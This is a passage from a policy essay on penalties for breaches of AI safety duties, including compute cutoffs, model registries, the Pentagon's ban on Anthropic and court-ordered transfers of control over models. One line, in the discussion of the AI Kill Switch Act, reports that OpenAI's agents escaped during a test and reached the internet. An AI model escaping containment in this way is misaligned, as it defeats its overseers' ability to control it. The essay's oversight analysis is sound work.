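In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). He has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. But on 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track the location of processors for government audits. Tracking is therefore feasible for customers who cooperate, which smugglers may not do.

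Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reports that by 4 December congressional leaders had agreed to attach the act to the annual defence bill. Congress had not yet passed the combined bill, but it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. As of November, the Trump administration had not endorsed the chip measures, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

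### Developers with their own data centres, and developers abroad

Cutting off computing power to a developer that rents it can stop even the models its staff use in-house, which withdrawal from the market cannot do. But a cutoff would do little to a developer that owns its data centres. Suppose it has 200,000 H100s and every supplier refuses to sell it more. Running them at 40% of full speed, it could still perform 10²⁶ operations in about two weeks. It would fall behind its rivals only slowly, as they bought newer chips.

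Google also designs its own AI chips, so a regulator would have to stop the factories that make them. The regulator could ask an electricity company to cut power to the data centre, but that would shut down every other service in the building. Renewable chip licences are attractive mainly because they would work on chips a developer already has.

A regulator may have to act mainly through gatekeepers, such as chip designers, when a developer is abroad. A regulator in Washington may never collect a fine from a company in another country, but it can tell American chip designers whom not to supply, and much of the world's AI runs on their chips.

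The threat works only if the developer has access to lose. American rules already restrict Chinese companies' access to large amounts of computing power, however careful they are about safety. Cutting them off for a breach would add little unless the United States first offered more access to companies that met safety duties. The threat should work better against a developer in France or the United Arab Emirates. Using it frequently would encourage foreign developers to switch to other suppliers, such as the Chinese chipmaker Huawei.

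### Letting businesses use only registered models

Customers can also help enforce safety duties. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes national registers of frontier models. Before deploying a model, a developer would submit information such as its size, the computing power used to train it, its security standards and the results of any tests. The developer would then confirm or update the entry twice a year. Businesses that use frontier models would have to verify that those models were registered. This requirement would be the main means of enforcement, followed by fines set as a percentage of the developer's turnover.

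The loss could be far larger than most fines. Suppose a developer has $20 billion in yearly turnover, 80% of it from businesses that would have to obey the register. If its models were off the register for 30 days, it would lose about $1.3 billion in revenue. If half of that would have been profit, the threat would deter a breach worth $50 million to the developer if the chance of detection were at least about 8%.

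McKernon and colleagues want a register of models without licensing or mandatory safety standards. A developer that honestly registered a dangerous model would have met its duty, so penalties would mostly fall on developers that failed to register. Legislators could also let a regulator suspend a model's entry as a penalty for other breaches.

A business also has to know which model it is using. That is easy when it buys directly from the developer, but harder when the model is built into another company's accounting or design software. A developer could even run an unregistered version under a registered name, and most customers would not notice. A register also has no effect on a model the developer keeps in-house, because it has no outside users.

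### How the Pentagon's ban on Anthropic spread

A government can also refuse to buy from a developer and require its contractors to do the same. The US Defense Department did this to Anthropic in March 2026, in a dispute over terms of use rather than a safety breach. The department wanted Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of its Claude models, and Anthropic objected to mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. After talks failed, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had the company designated a supply-chain risk, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

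The ban extends beyond the department's own computers. Contractors may have to certify that they do not use Claude in defence work, and report and remove any use they find. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises them to look for indirect uses too. For example, a contractor might buy a coding tool without knowing whether it runs on Claude. The contractor then has to ask the toolmaker, which may have to ask its own suppliers. A small software company may find it cheaper to drop Claude for all its customers than to maintain a separate version for defence work. The department can enforce the ban without seeing any records of how Anthropic trains or tests its models.

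Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because the government had used two statutes. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for the company, finding that one designation was invalid under its statute and unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's public statements, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority held that the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act does not require malice. It reasoned that Anthropic could train its restrictions into a model, so the department could reasonably worry that a defence system using Claude might fail to work as expected. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. In her view, Congress wrote the act to address threats such as foreign sabotage,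 not an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product.

Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October. Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November. No decision was known by early December. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree to a rehearing, because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. Until it agrees, the second designation stands and contractors must comply with it.

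### Use against political opponents

Seventeen former national security officials, who served under presidents of both parties, told the court that the designation was politically motivated. They warned that the ruling would let any administration punish a company that "falls out of favor". MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports their argument that the department made its decision before finding reasons for it. Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March, four days after announcing the result.

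That order of events looks bad, but the D.C. Circuit's majority found that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a chance to contest the decision, and it rejected the claim that the department had punished the company for its views. Even if the majority is right, the department was negotiating a contract with Anthropic while it had the power to ban the company from other firms' defence work. The former officials also expect developers to build fewer safeguards if any safeguard the department dislikes can lead to a ban, whereas a safety penalty should lead them to build more.

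A law that cut off developers for safety breaches could guard against this. It could allow a listing only for a breach defined in advance, require published reasons, and end the listing after a few weeks unless a judge extends it. An agency negotiating to buy the developer's models should have no say in the listing. These limits would slow the regulator, but it could still use a short suspension in an emergency.

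### Harm to customers who did nothing wrong

When a developer loses its computing power, every hospital or software company that relies on its models loses access to them, much as Claude Fable 5's users did in June. The new export rule reduces this disruption by giving data centres that already serve restricted companies 90 days to get a licence. A similar delay would be too long for a dangerous model. Suspending one model's entry on a register would do less damage than cutting off the whole developer, because customers could switch to the developer's older models the same day.

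Gatekeepers may also refuse customers who are not on any list. A provider is rarely certain who is behind an account. If c is the chance that a customer is one it should refuse, it will turn the customer away when

c × d × L ≥ m

With the earlier figures, the provider refuses anyone it thinks at least 10% likely to be a forbidden customer. If its estimates are accurate, nine out of ten customers just above that threshold are innocent. Start-ups with complicated foreign ownership would suffer most, because they are hard to check and bring in little profit.

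Regulators can reduce this by punishing a gatekeeper only if it serves a company named on the list or skips a specified check. However, a listed company can then evade the list by buying through a new subsidiary. The Bureau chose the stricter approach for its export rule, which makes sense when thousands of companies might be buying on behalf of someone else. For safety breaches, a list of names would usually be enough, because very few companies rent tens of thousands of chips at once and a cloud provider can afford to find out who they are.

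## Transferring control of the system to others

A transfer of control gives someone else power over a developer's model, the records of what it did and the staff who understand it. The developer would otherwise keep all three, even after losing its suppliers and customers. No law in force appears to impose such a transfer for breaching an AI safety duty, so the evidence comes from proposals and from takeovers in other industries.

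| Form | What passes | To whom | What the developer or its owners keep | Nearest example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor with a veto | The power to block decisions | An official or outside expert | Daily management and all property | Dutch minister's order at Nexperia, 2025 |
| Court-appointed administrator | Deciding votes on the board or among shareholders | A person the court chooses | Ownership, without the say that goes with it | Dutch court's measures at Nexperia, 2025 |
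| Receiver for the whole company | All the powers of owners and managers | A public agency or a private person | A claim to whatever is left after creditors | Silicon Valley Bank, 2023 |
| Forced sale | Ownership | A private buyer | The price | TikTok's US business, 2026 |
| Assignment of one model | The weights and the right to run them | A public body or consortium | The rest of the company | Avin's blueprint, a proposal |
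| State ownership | The shares or the assets | The state | Compensation, where the law requires it | None among frontier developers |

The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues that the word "nationalization" hides the important questions of who holds a model and who decides on its release. That is right as far as safety goes, because a state could own every share in a company and still leave the same engineers running the same unsafe model, while a monitor could stop them without owning any of it.

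### Punishment or protection

An authority has to prove that a developer broke a duty before it can take away the developer's system as punishment. If the purpose is protection, the authority has to show instead that the system is dangerous, which can be true even if the developer obeyed every rule.

Avin's blueprint includes transferring ownership of dangerous models as a protective measure. A developer would have exclusive use of its model for some years after release, an idea taken from drug patents. Outside auditors would then examine the model at regular intervals, drawing on what people had learned from using it. If the auditors found it dangerous, ownership would pass to a national body or an international consortium "for safe operation". Otherwise, the developer or somebody else would release it as open source.

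The developer would lose its exclusive rights either way, so the threat of a transfer would hardly deter it. The transfer also comes years after release, which is too late for a model that is dangerous from the start. For such models, the blueprint relies on stopping development before release. Avin marks the bodies that would take over dangerous models as "Not Started", and none is known to exist.

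Transferring control of a system can penalize the developer far more than deterrence requires. If a $500 million penalty is enough to deter a breach, taking a model worth $20 billion imposes forty times the penalty needed. A court could instead fine the developer $500 million and leave it in control of the model.

Transferring control makes more sense when the developer has shown that it can't be trusted with the model, for instance by using it secretly after an order to stop. The transfer then both punishes the developer and protects the public, and the law should treat these purposes separately. The court can fine the developer for defying the order and end the transfer when the danger has passed.

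### Silicon Valley Bank

American bank regulators have the most practice at taking over companies. On Thursday 9 March 2023, customers of Silicon Valley Bank tried to withdraw $42 billion. The next day California's banking regulator closed the bank and appointed the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) as receiver. Under the Federal Deposit Insurance Act, the receiver immediately takes over the powers of a bank's shareholders, directors and officers. By Monday customers could access their money through a temporary bank the FDIC had set up, and two weeks later First Citizens Bank agreed to buy most of the business.

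The act's grounds for appointing a receiver include insolvency, hiding records from examiners, and wilfully violating an order to stop an unsafe practice. An AI law could copy the last two, since an authority can prove them without predicting what a model might do.

The speed of an FDIC takeover is harder to copy. The FDIC has staff who specialize in taking over failed banks, large banks must file plans describing how someone else could wind them up, and examiners regularly see banks' books. Silicon Valley Bank still failed, with 31 open warnings from its supervisors at the time.

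### Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy mortgages from American lenders. In July 2008, as house prices fell, Congress passed the Housing and Economic Recovery Act. The Act let a new regulator, the Federal Housing Finance Agency, put either company into conservatorship. A conservator runs a company to preserve it, whereas a receiver usually winds it up. The agency took over both companies on 6 September 2008, with the consent of their boards.

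The companies kept operating and the mortgage market survived. The Treasury put about $190 billion into them and received a new class of shares, plus the right to buy 79.9% of their ordinary shares. In 2012 it changed the terms to give itself nearly all the companies' profits. Shareholders sued, and in *Collins v. Yellen* (2021) the Supreme Court held that the agency had stayed within its powers as conservator, because the act let it put the public's interests ahead of the companies'.

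Officials had described the conservatorship as temporary, but it was still in place 17 years later. The act set no deadline for ending it, and the Treasury was earning money from it.

### Nexperia

Nexperia is a Dutch chipmaker owned by the Chinese company Wingtech. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economy minister used the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 law that the government had never used before, to gain power over the company's decisions. For one year, he could block or reverse any that threatened the supply of chips to Europe. He did not take over production or the shares.

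A court in Amsterdam went further at the request of some of Nexperia's managers. In the first week of October it suspended the Chinese chief executive, gave an independent director the deciding vote on the board, and placed all but one share under a custodian's management.

China responded on 4 October by stopping Nexperia's Chinese operations from exporting. Factories there packaged around 70% of the company's chips, and carmakers on several continents soon ran short. The Chinese subsidiary told its staff that they did not have to follow instructions from the head office in Nijmegen, and the head office stopped sending it silicon wafers. The minister suspended his order on 19 November. The court's measures stayed in force, and in February 2026 the court ordered a full investigation of the company.

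The Dutch authorities took control of the head office within days but never gained control of the factories in China. A receiver for an AI developer could face the same problem if one of the company's foreign subsidiaries kept a copy of its weights in a data centre abroad. The subsidiary, or the government where it operates, could refuse to hand over the copy. Unlike a chip factory, the subsidiary could keep operating without supplies from the head office.

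### TikTok

In April 2024 Congress passed a law requiring the Chinese company ByteDance to sell TikTok's US business by 19 January 2025 or have the app banned. The law applied its penalties to app stores and hosting companies, which risked $5,000 per user if they kept serving TikTok after the deadline. The Supreme Court upheld the law two days before the deadline.

President Trump then postponed enforcement several times, and the sale closed on 22 January 2026, a year late. Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Emirati fund MGX each took 15% of a new American company. ByteDance kept just under 20% and licensed its recommendation algorithm to the new company, which was to retrain it on American users' data.

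Congress acted against TikTok because of who owned it, and the government did not have to prove any breach. The sale shows that a forced seller can keep part of its most important asset. If a frontier developer sold a dangerous model on similar terms, it could keep the original weights and lose little except some of its customers. It would also have months to make copies during the negotiations.

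### A transfer, step by step

Suppose a court has ordered a developer to stop using an in-house model, and an employee produces dated logs showing that staff still use it.

Legislators would have to define in advance what triggers a transfer of control. Defying a suspension order would be a good trigger, because the authority would only have to prove that the model was still running. If the law required only an "unacceptable risk", the two sides would spend the first weeks arguing about what that meant, as Anthropic and the White House did over Fable 5.

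The authority then applies to a judge without telling the developer. American federal judges can issue a temporary restraining order this way, normally for up to 14 days, after which the developer gets a hearing. The order should name the receiver, list exactly what the developer must hand over and state what its staff must do. If officials could skip this step, the developer would lose its most valuable asset before anyone independent had looked at the evidence.

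The next step is to freeze the copies quickly, because someone could send a two-terabyte model out of a building in about 27 minutes over a connection of ten gigabits a second. Cloud providers and network engineers therefore need instructions before the developer's managers hear of the order. They would block large outgoing transfers and stop anyone from deleting model files or logs. If the freeze came an hour late, the receiver might get the model and never learn who else had it.

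The receiver can then take over the system itself, which has several parts.

| What the receiver needs | What fails without it |
|---|---|
| Model weights, including versions saved during training | The old managers can still run the model, or finish a newer one |
| Code, including the filters that screen requests | The model may not run, or may run without its safeguards |
| Credentials: passwords, encryption keys and administrator accounts | Former managers can log in, lock the receiver out or switch the model back on |
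| Computing contracts | The provider can cut off service, including to hospitals that use the company's safe models |
| Key staff | Nobody can tell a serious alarm from a routine one |

A court can order people to hand over passwords, but it will not normally force them to keep working for a new boss. OpenAI's board had the legal power to dismiss chief executive Sam Altman in November 2023, but he was back within five days after more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. A receiver should therefore offer essential staff retention pay on the first day. It should also have outside engineers on standby who know the type of system, even if they have never seen that model.

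The receiver would usually shut down the dangerous model and keep the older ones running, so that customers did not lose all service. It might still have to run the dangerous model in isolation to find out what went wrong, which would require chips and electricity as well as the weights. If the law does not fund this, the receiver will be tempted to raise the money by selling access to the model.

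The transfer should end by a fixed date with one of three results. The developer gets the system back if it has fixed the fault or if the evidence clears the developer. A buyer takes over if the owners remain untrustworthy but the model can be made safe. The system is shut down if nobody should run the model. Without a deadline, a temporary arrangement can last for many years, as the conservatorship of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac has since 2008.

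### What the authority can verify, and when

The authority should need much stronger evidence to transfer control than to order a three-day suspension. If it acted on two independent warning signs, as in the earlier example, it would take over a compliant company almost one time in four. American courts require "clear and convincing evidence", an intermediate standard, for some serious civil orders, and a transfer of control should have to meet at least that standard.

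Nobody can show at the handover that the developer kept no copy, for the same reasons that nobody can prove deletion. The receiver can investigate more thoroughly than an outside regulator because it can read the network logs, check which employees opened the model's files and question the engineers. But a careful employee could have copied the weights months earlier, and logs that the company controlled until the handover may be incomplete. If a copy survives, the developer and the receiver both control the model after the transfer.

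After control is transferred, the regulator runs the laboratory it previously could not enter. It can see everything, including the test records, the internal messages and the model itself.

Bank receivers make full use of such access. In January 2025 the FDIC sued 17 former directors and officers of Silicon Valley Bank, accusing them of mismanaging the bank's risks. A receiver at an AI company could likewise find out whether managers knew about skipped tests and whether the company lied in its reports to the state.

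A regulator that suspects a breach but has no right of inspection could be tempted to seek control of the system just to look at the files. Judges can guard against that by considering only the evidence the regulator had before the transfer, so that nothing found later can justify it. They could also first appoint a monitor with access to records and a veto over use of the model, but no power to run it. In most cases that would give the state the evidence it lacked, with far less harm if the suspicion proved wrong.

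### Seizure powers in American law

A president who wanted to take over an AI developer would need authority from Congress. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled against him six to three that June in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*.

In *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) looked for statutes that could help the government oversee frontier developers. They considered the Defense Production Act of 1950 among the most promising. The parts still in force when they wrote let the President prioritize government contracts, allocate resources, offer subsidies and demand information. Congress had let four of the original seven parts lapse, including one that had allowed the government to requisition property.

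The International Emergency Economic Powers Act allows broad economic sanctions in a declared emergency. Sanctions can cut a company off from its business partners, but they do not put a new manager in charge of it.

Section 606(c) of the Communications Act of 1934 is closer to a true seizure power. In a national emergency, it allows the government to close or take control of electronic "devices", which Bullock and colleagues think might include computers and servers. They think the government is unlikely to use it for AI oversight. It would also be hard to use, because a government holding the servers would still need the passwords and the engineers. Officials did not need any of these powers in June, when export controls were enough to take two Anthropic models offline within a day.

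### Seizure and nationalisation clauses in bills

The clearest seizure clause is in the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act, a draft published in April 2024 by the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group. No member of Congress is known to have introduced it. The group's *Model Legislation* (2024) lists emergency powers among its main policies, alongside permits, hardware monitoring and changes to civil liability.

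According to *RTFB*, the blogger thezvi's section-by-section reading of the draft, the President could declare an emergency for up to a year over a security risk from AI, and only Congress could extend it. During the emergency, the government could seize model weights, suspend permits, limit access to hardware or halt all frontier AI development. Anyone who ignored an emergency order and failed to take the steps in their power would commit a felony punishable by 10 to 25 years in prison.

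A critic had said the powers could last six months. Jason Green-Lowe, who led the Center, defended them in *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine*, replying that they would lapse after two months without presidential approval. The two descriptions are compatible if the head of the new agency could act first and then needed the President's approval to continue.

Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute called the draft the most authoritarian technology bill he had ever read. thezvi shares the fear that a government allowed to break rules in an emergency will invent emergencies. But he asks what critics would want a president to do about an imminent catastrophe other than order the system to stop, and he thinks presidents would do so with or without a statute. This is a strong argument for a power to shut a model down, but a weaker one for seizing the weights, which would help only if the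 developer might disobey the shutdown or the weights might be stolen.

The Hawley–Blumenthal bill, US Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), would impose daily fines and require the Department of Energy's testing programme to develop options for Congress, "including potential nationalization or other strategic measures", in case artificial superintelligence seemed likely to arise. The bill gives no power to nationalise anything, and Congress would have to pass another law to carry out any of the options.

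Another clause, which could matter sooner, would require developers to give the Energy Secretary their code, training data and model weights on request if the programme needed them. The developer would keep its own copy and continue operating, so the government would have access to the system without controlling it. Still, having working copies would make a later government takeover much easier.

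The Cairo Review reports that a draft bill from Senator Marsha Blackburn contains similar language about nationalisation, and interprets this as a sign of contingency planning. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Trump America AI Act Is a Disaster* calls it "a bridge too far" that her bill would force companies to hand over trade secrets. The paper instead favours having the Center for AI Standards and Innovation test models in cooperation with their developers.

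The Sanders–Casar bill comes closest to using transfer as a punishment, because it includes forfeiture of assets and intellectual property. Forfeited property normally goes to the government, which could therefore take a developer's model after a breach. News coverage of the bill does not explain what the government would then do with the model.

Most members of Congress who want emergency powers would leave the model with its developer. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* in July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. The bill would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a developer to restrict or shut down a model after a serious incident. The developer would have to preserve the weights and automatic logs of the system's actions, then confirm that it had obeyed the order. The department would verify this through an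 audit, remote data, a site visit or other forensic work. Penalties for disobeying could reach $20 million a day.

A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider the order, which would stay in force meanwhile. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington.

The bill oddly excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents escaped during a test. The government could argue that the test stopped being structured once the agents reached the internet, but a court might not agree. Otherwise the bill provides most of the benefits of a control transfer. It allows an inspection after the order, preserves the evidence and stops the model, without anyone having to learn how to run the company.

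### Paying for what the state takes

The Fifth Amendment requires the US government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. For a leading model, that could mean tens of billions of dollars. A temporary takeover can also require compensation. In *United States v. Pewee Coal Co.* (1951), the Supreme Court made the government compensate a mine owner for losses during a wartime seizure that lasted about five months.

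Whether the state has to compensate the developer depends partly on why it took the model. Courts do not usually treat the lawful forfeiture of property used in wrongdoing as a taking, although the ban on excessive fines limits punitive forfeitures. A developer that defied a court order would therefore have a weak claim to compensation. The claim would be much stronger if a careful developer's model turned out to be dangerous, and it should be, because otherwise one company would bear the whole cost of protecting everyone else.

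Passing the law early might reduce the compensation the government owes. In 2022 a federal appeals court rejected takings claims over the profits of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, partly because companies already subject to a conservatorship law had no right to keep the conservator out. A developer that trained its model after Congress had created a power to transfer control would face the same argument. The model's market price would also be low if no buyer could lawfully run it.

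### Whether the model would be safer

A receiver may understand the system less well than the people it replaces, so it may misread a warning or remove a safeguard it does not recognise. The Cairo Review makes a related point about China, where a nationalised laboratory that lost its best researchers could fall behind even with privileged access to state computing power. Falling behind is a commercial problem rather than a safety one, and it may even be welcome if the model is dangerous.

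Moving the model increases the risk of theft because more people handle the weights, they work under pressure, and some may have just lost their jobs. It is best to move as little as possible. The receiver can leave the files in the same data centre and change who holds the keys, which transfers control without creating a new copy.

Let s be the chance that a dangerous model causes a disaster if its developer keeps it under suspension, and t the chance that it does so during or after a transfer. The transfer makes people safer only if

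t < s

The deletion example assumed that s was 2%. If a hurried takeover by outsiders carries a 3% risk, the authority should leave the model with its developer and watch it more closely. For a developer that has already defied a suspension order, s might be 20%, and even a fairly clumsy receiver would be an improvement. Nobody can measure either risk precisely, but an authority that asks for a transfer should at least have to estimate both.

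### The state as owner

Taking dangerous models from companies concentrates control of them, and the new controller may be a government with an army. Avin lists the concentration of power by developers among the threats that his blueprint addresses, but leaves out the use of models for national security. A transfer to a national body could therefore replace a company's concentrated power with a government's. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic illustrates the risk. A government that cannot persuade a company to drop its limits on surveillance would have a motive to find a safety breach and appoint a manager more willing to drop them.

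An international consortium would make that harder, but it would be slow to set up, and a country is unlikely to hand its best model to a body that includes its rivals. A simpler protection is to limit the receiver's job. The court order could allow the receiver to secure, test and shut down the model, but not to improve it or lend it to the armed forces or intelligence agencies. A judge would have to approve any exception. These limits might not hold in a war, when a government would have the most reason to want the model.

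A regulator that becomes an owner also earns money from the thing it should restrain. The Treasury's share of Fannie Mae's and Freddie Mac's profits gave the government a reason to prolong its control. Something similar could happen in AI without a takeover. The US government has already bought a stake in the chipmaker Intel, and The Cairo Review reports that President Trump has shown interest in stakes in leading AI laboratories. If the government owned part of a laboratory, an official deciding whether to suspend its model would know that a suspension could cost the government money. If a receiver has to sell access to a model to cover its costs, a court should hold any profit until it decides who gets the company back.

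### A stronger motive to conceal

The threat of losing the whole company could make developers hide more evidence. Suppose a company worth $100 billion believes that destroying its logs would cut its chance of detection from 2% to 1%. On average, this would save it $6 million if the penalty is a $600 million fine, but $1 billion if the penalty is the loss of the company. In the second case, the managers would also be protecting their own jobs, which a fine seldom threatens.

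A state that depends on developers' own reports could promise that a developer will keep control of its system if it promptly reports a breach and obeys the orders that follow, unless the model is an immediate danger that no milder order can contain. The companies that lost control would then mainly be those that had destroyed evidence or defied a court. A manager would have a reason to keep the logs, because erasing them would put the company at greater risk of losing the system than reporting the breach would.

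That promise works only if the state has some chance of discovering the erasure. The state could improve its chances by requiring developers to store copies of their logs with an outside company, which would keep them sealed until a judge ordered their release. The company's staff would not need to read the logs, and the developer could not secretly destroy the copies.
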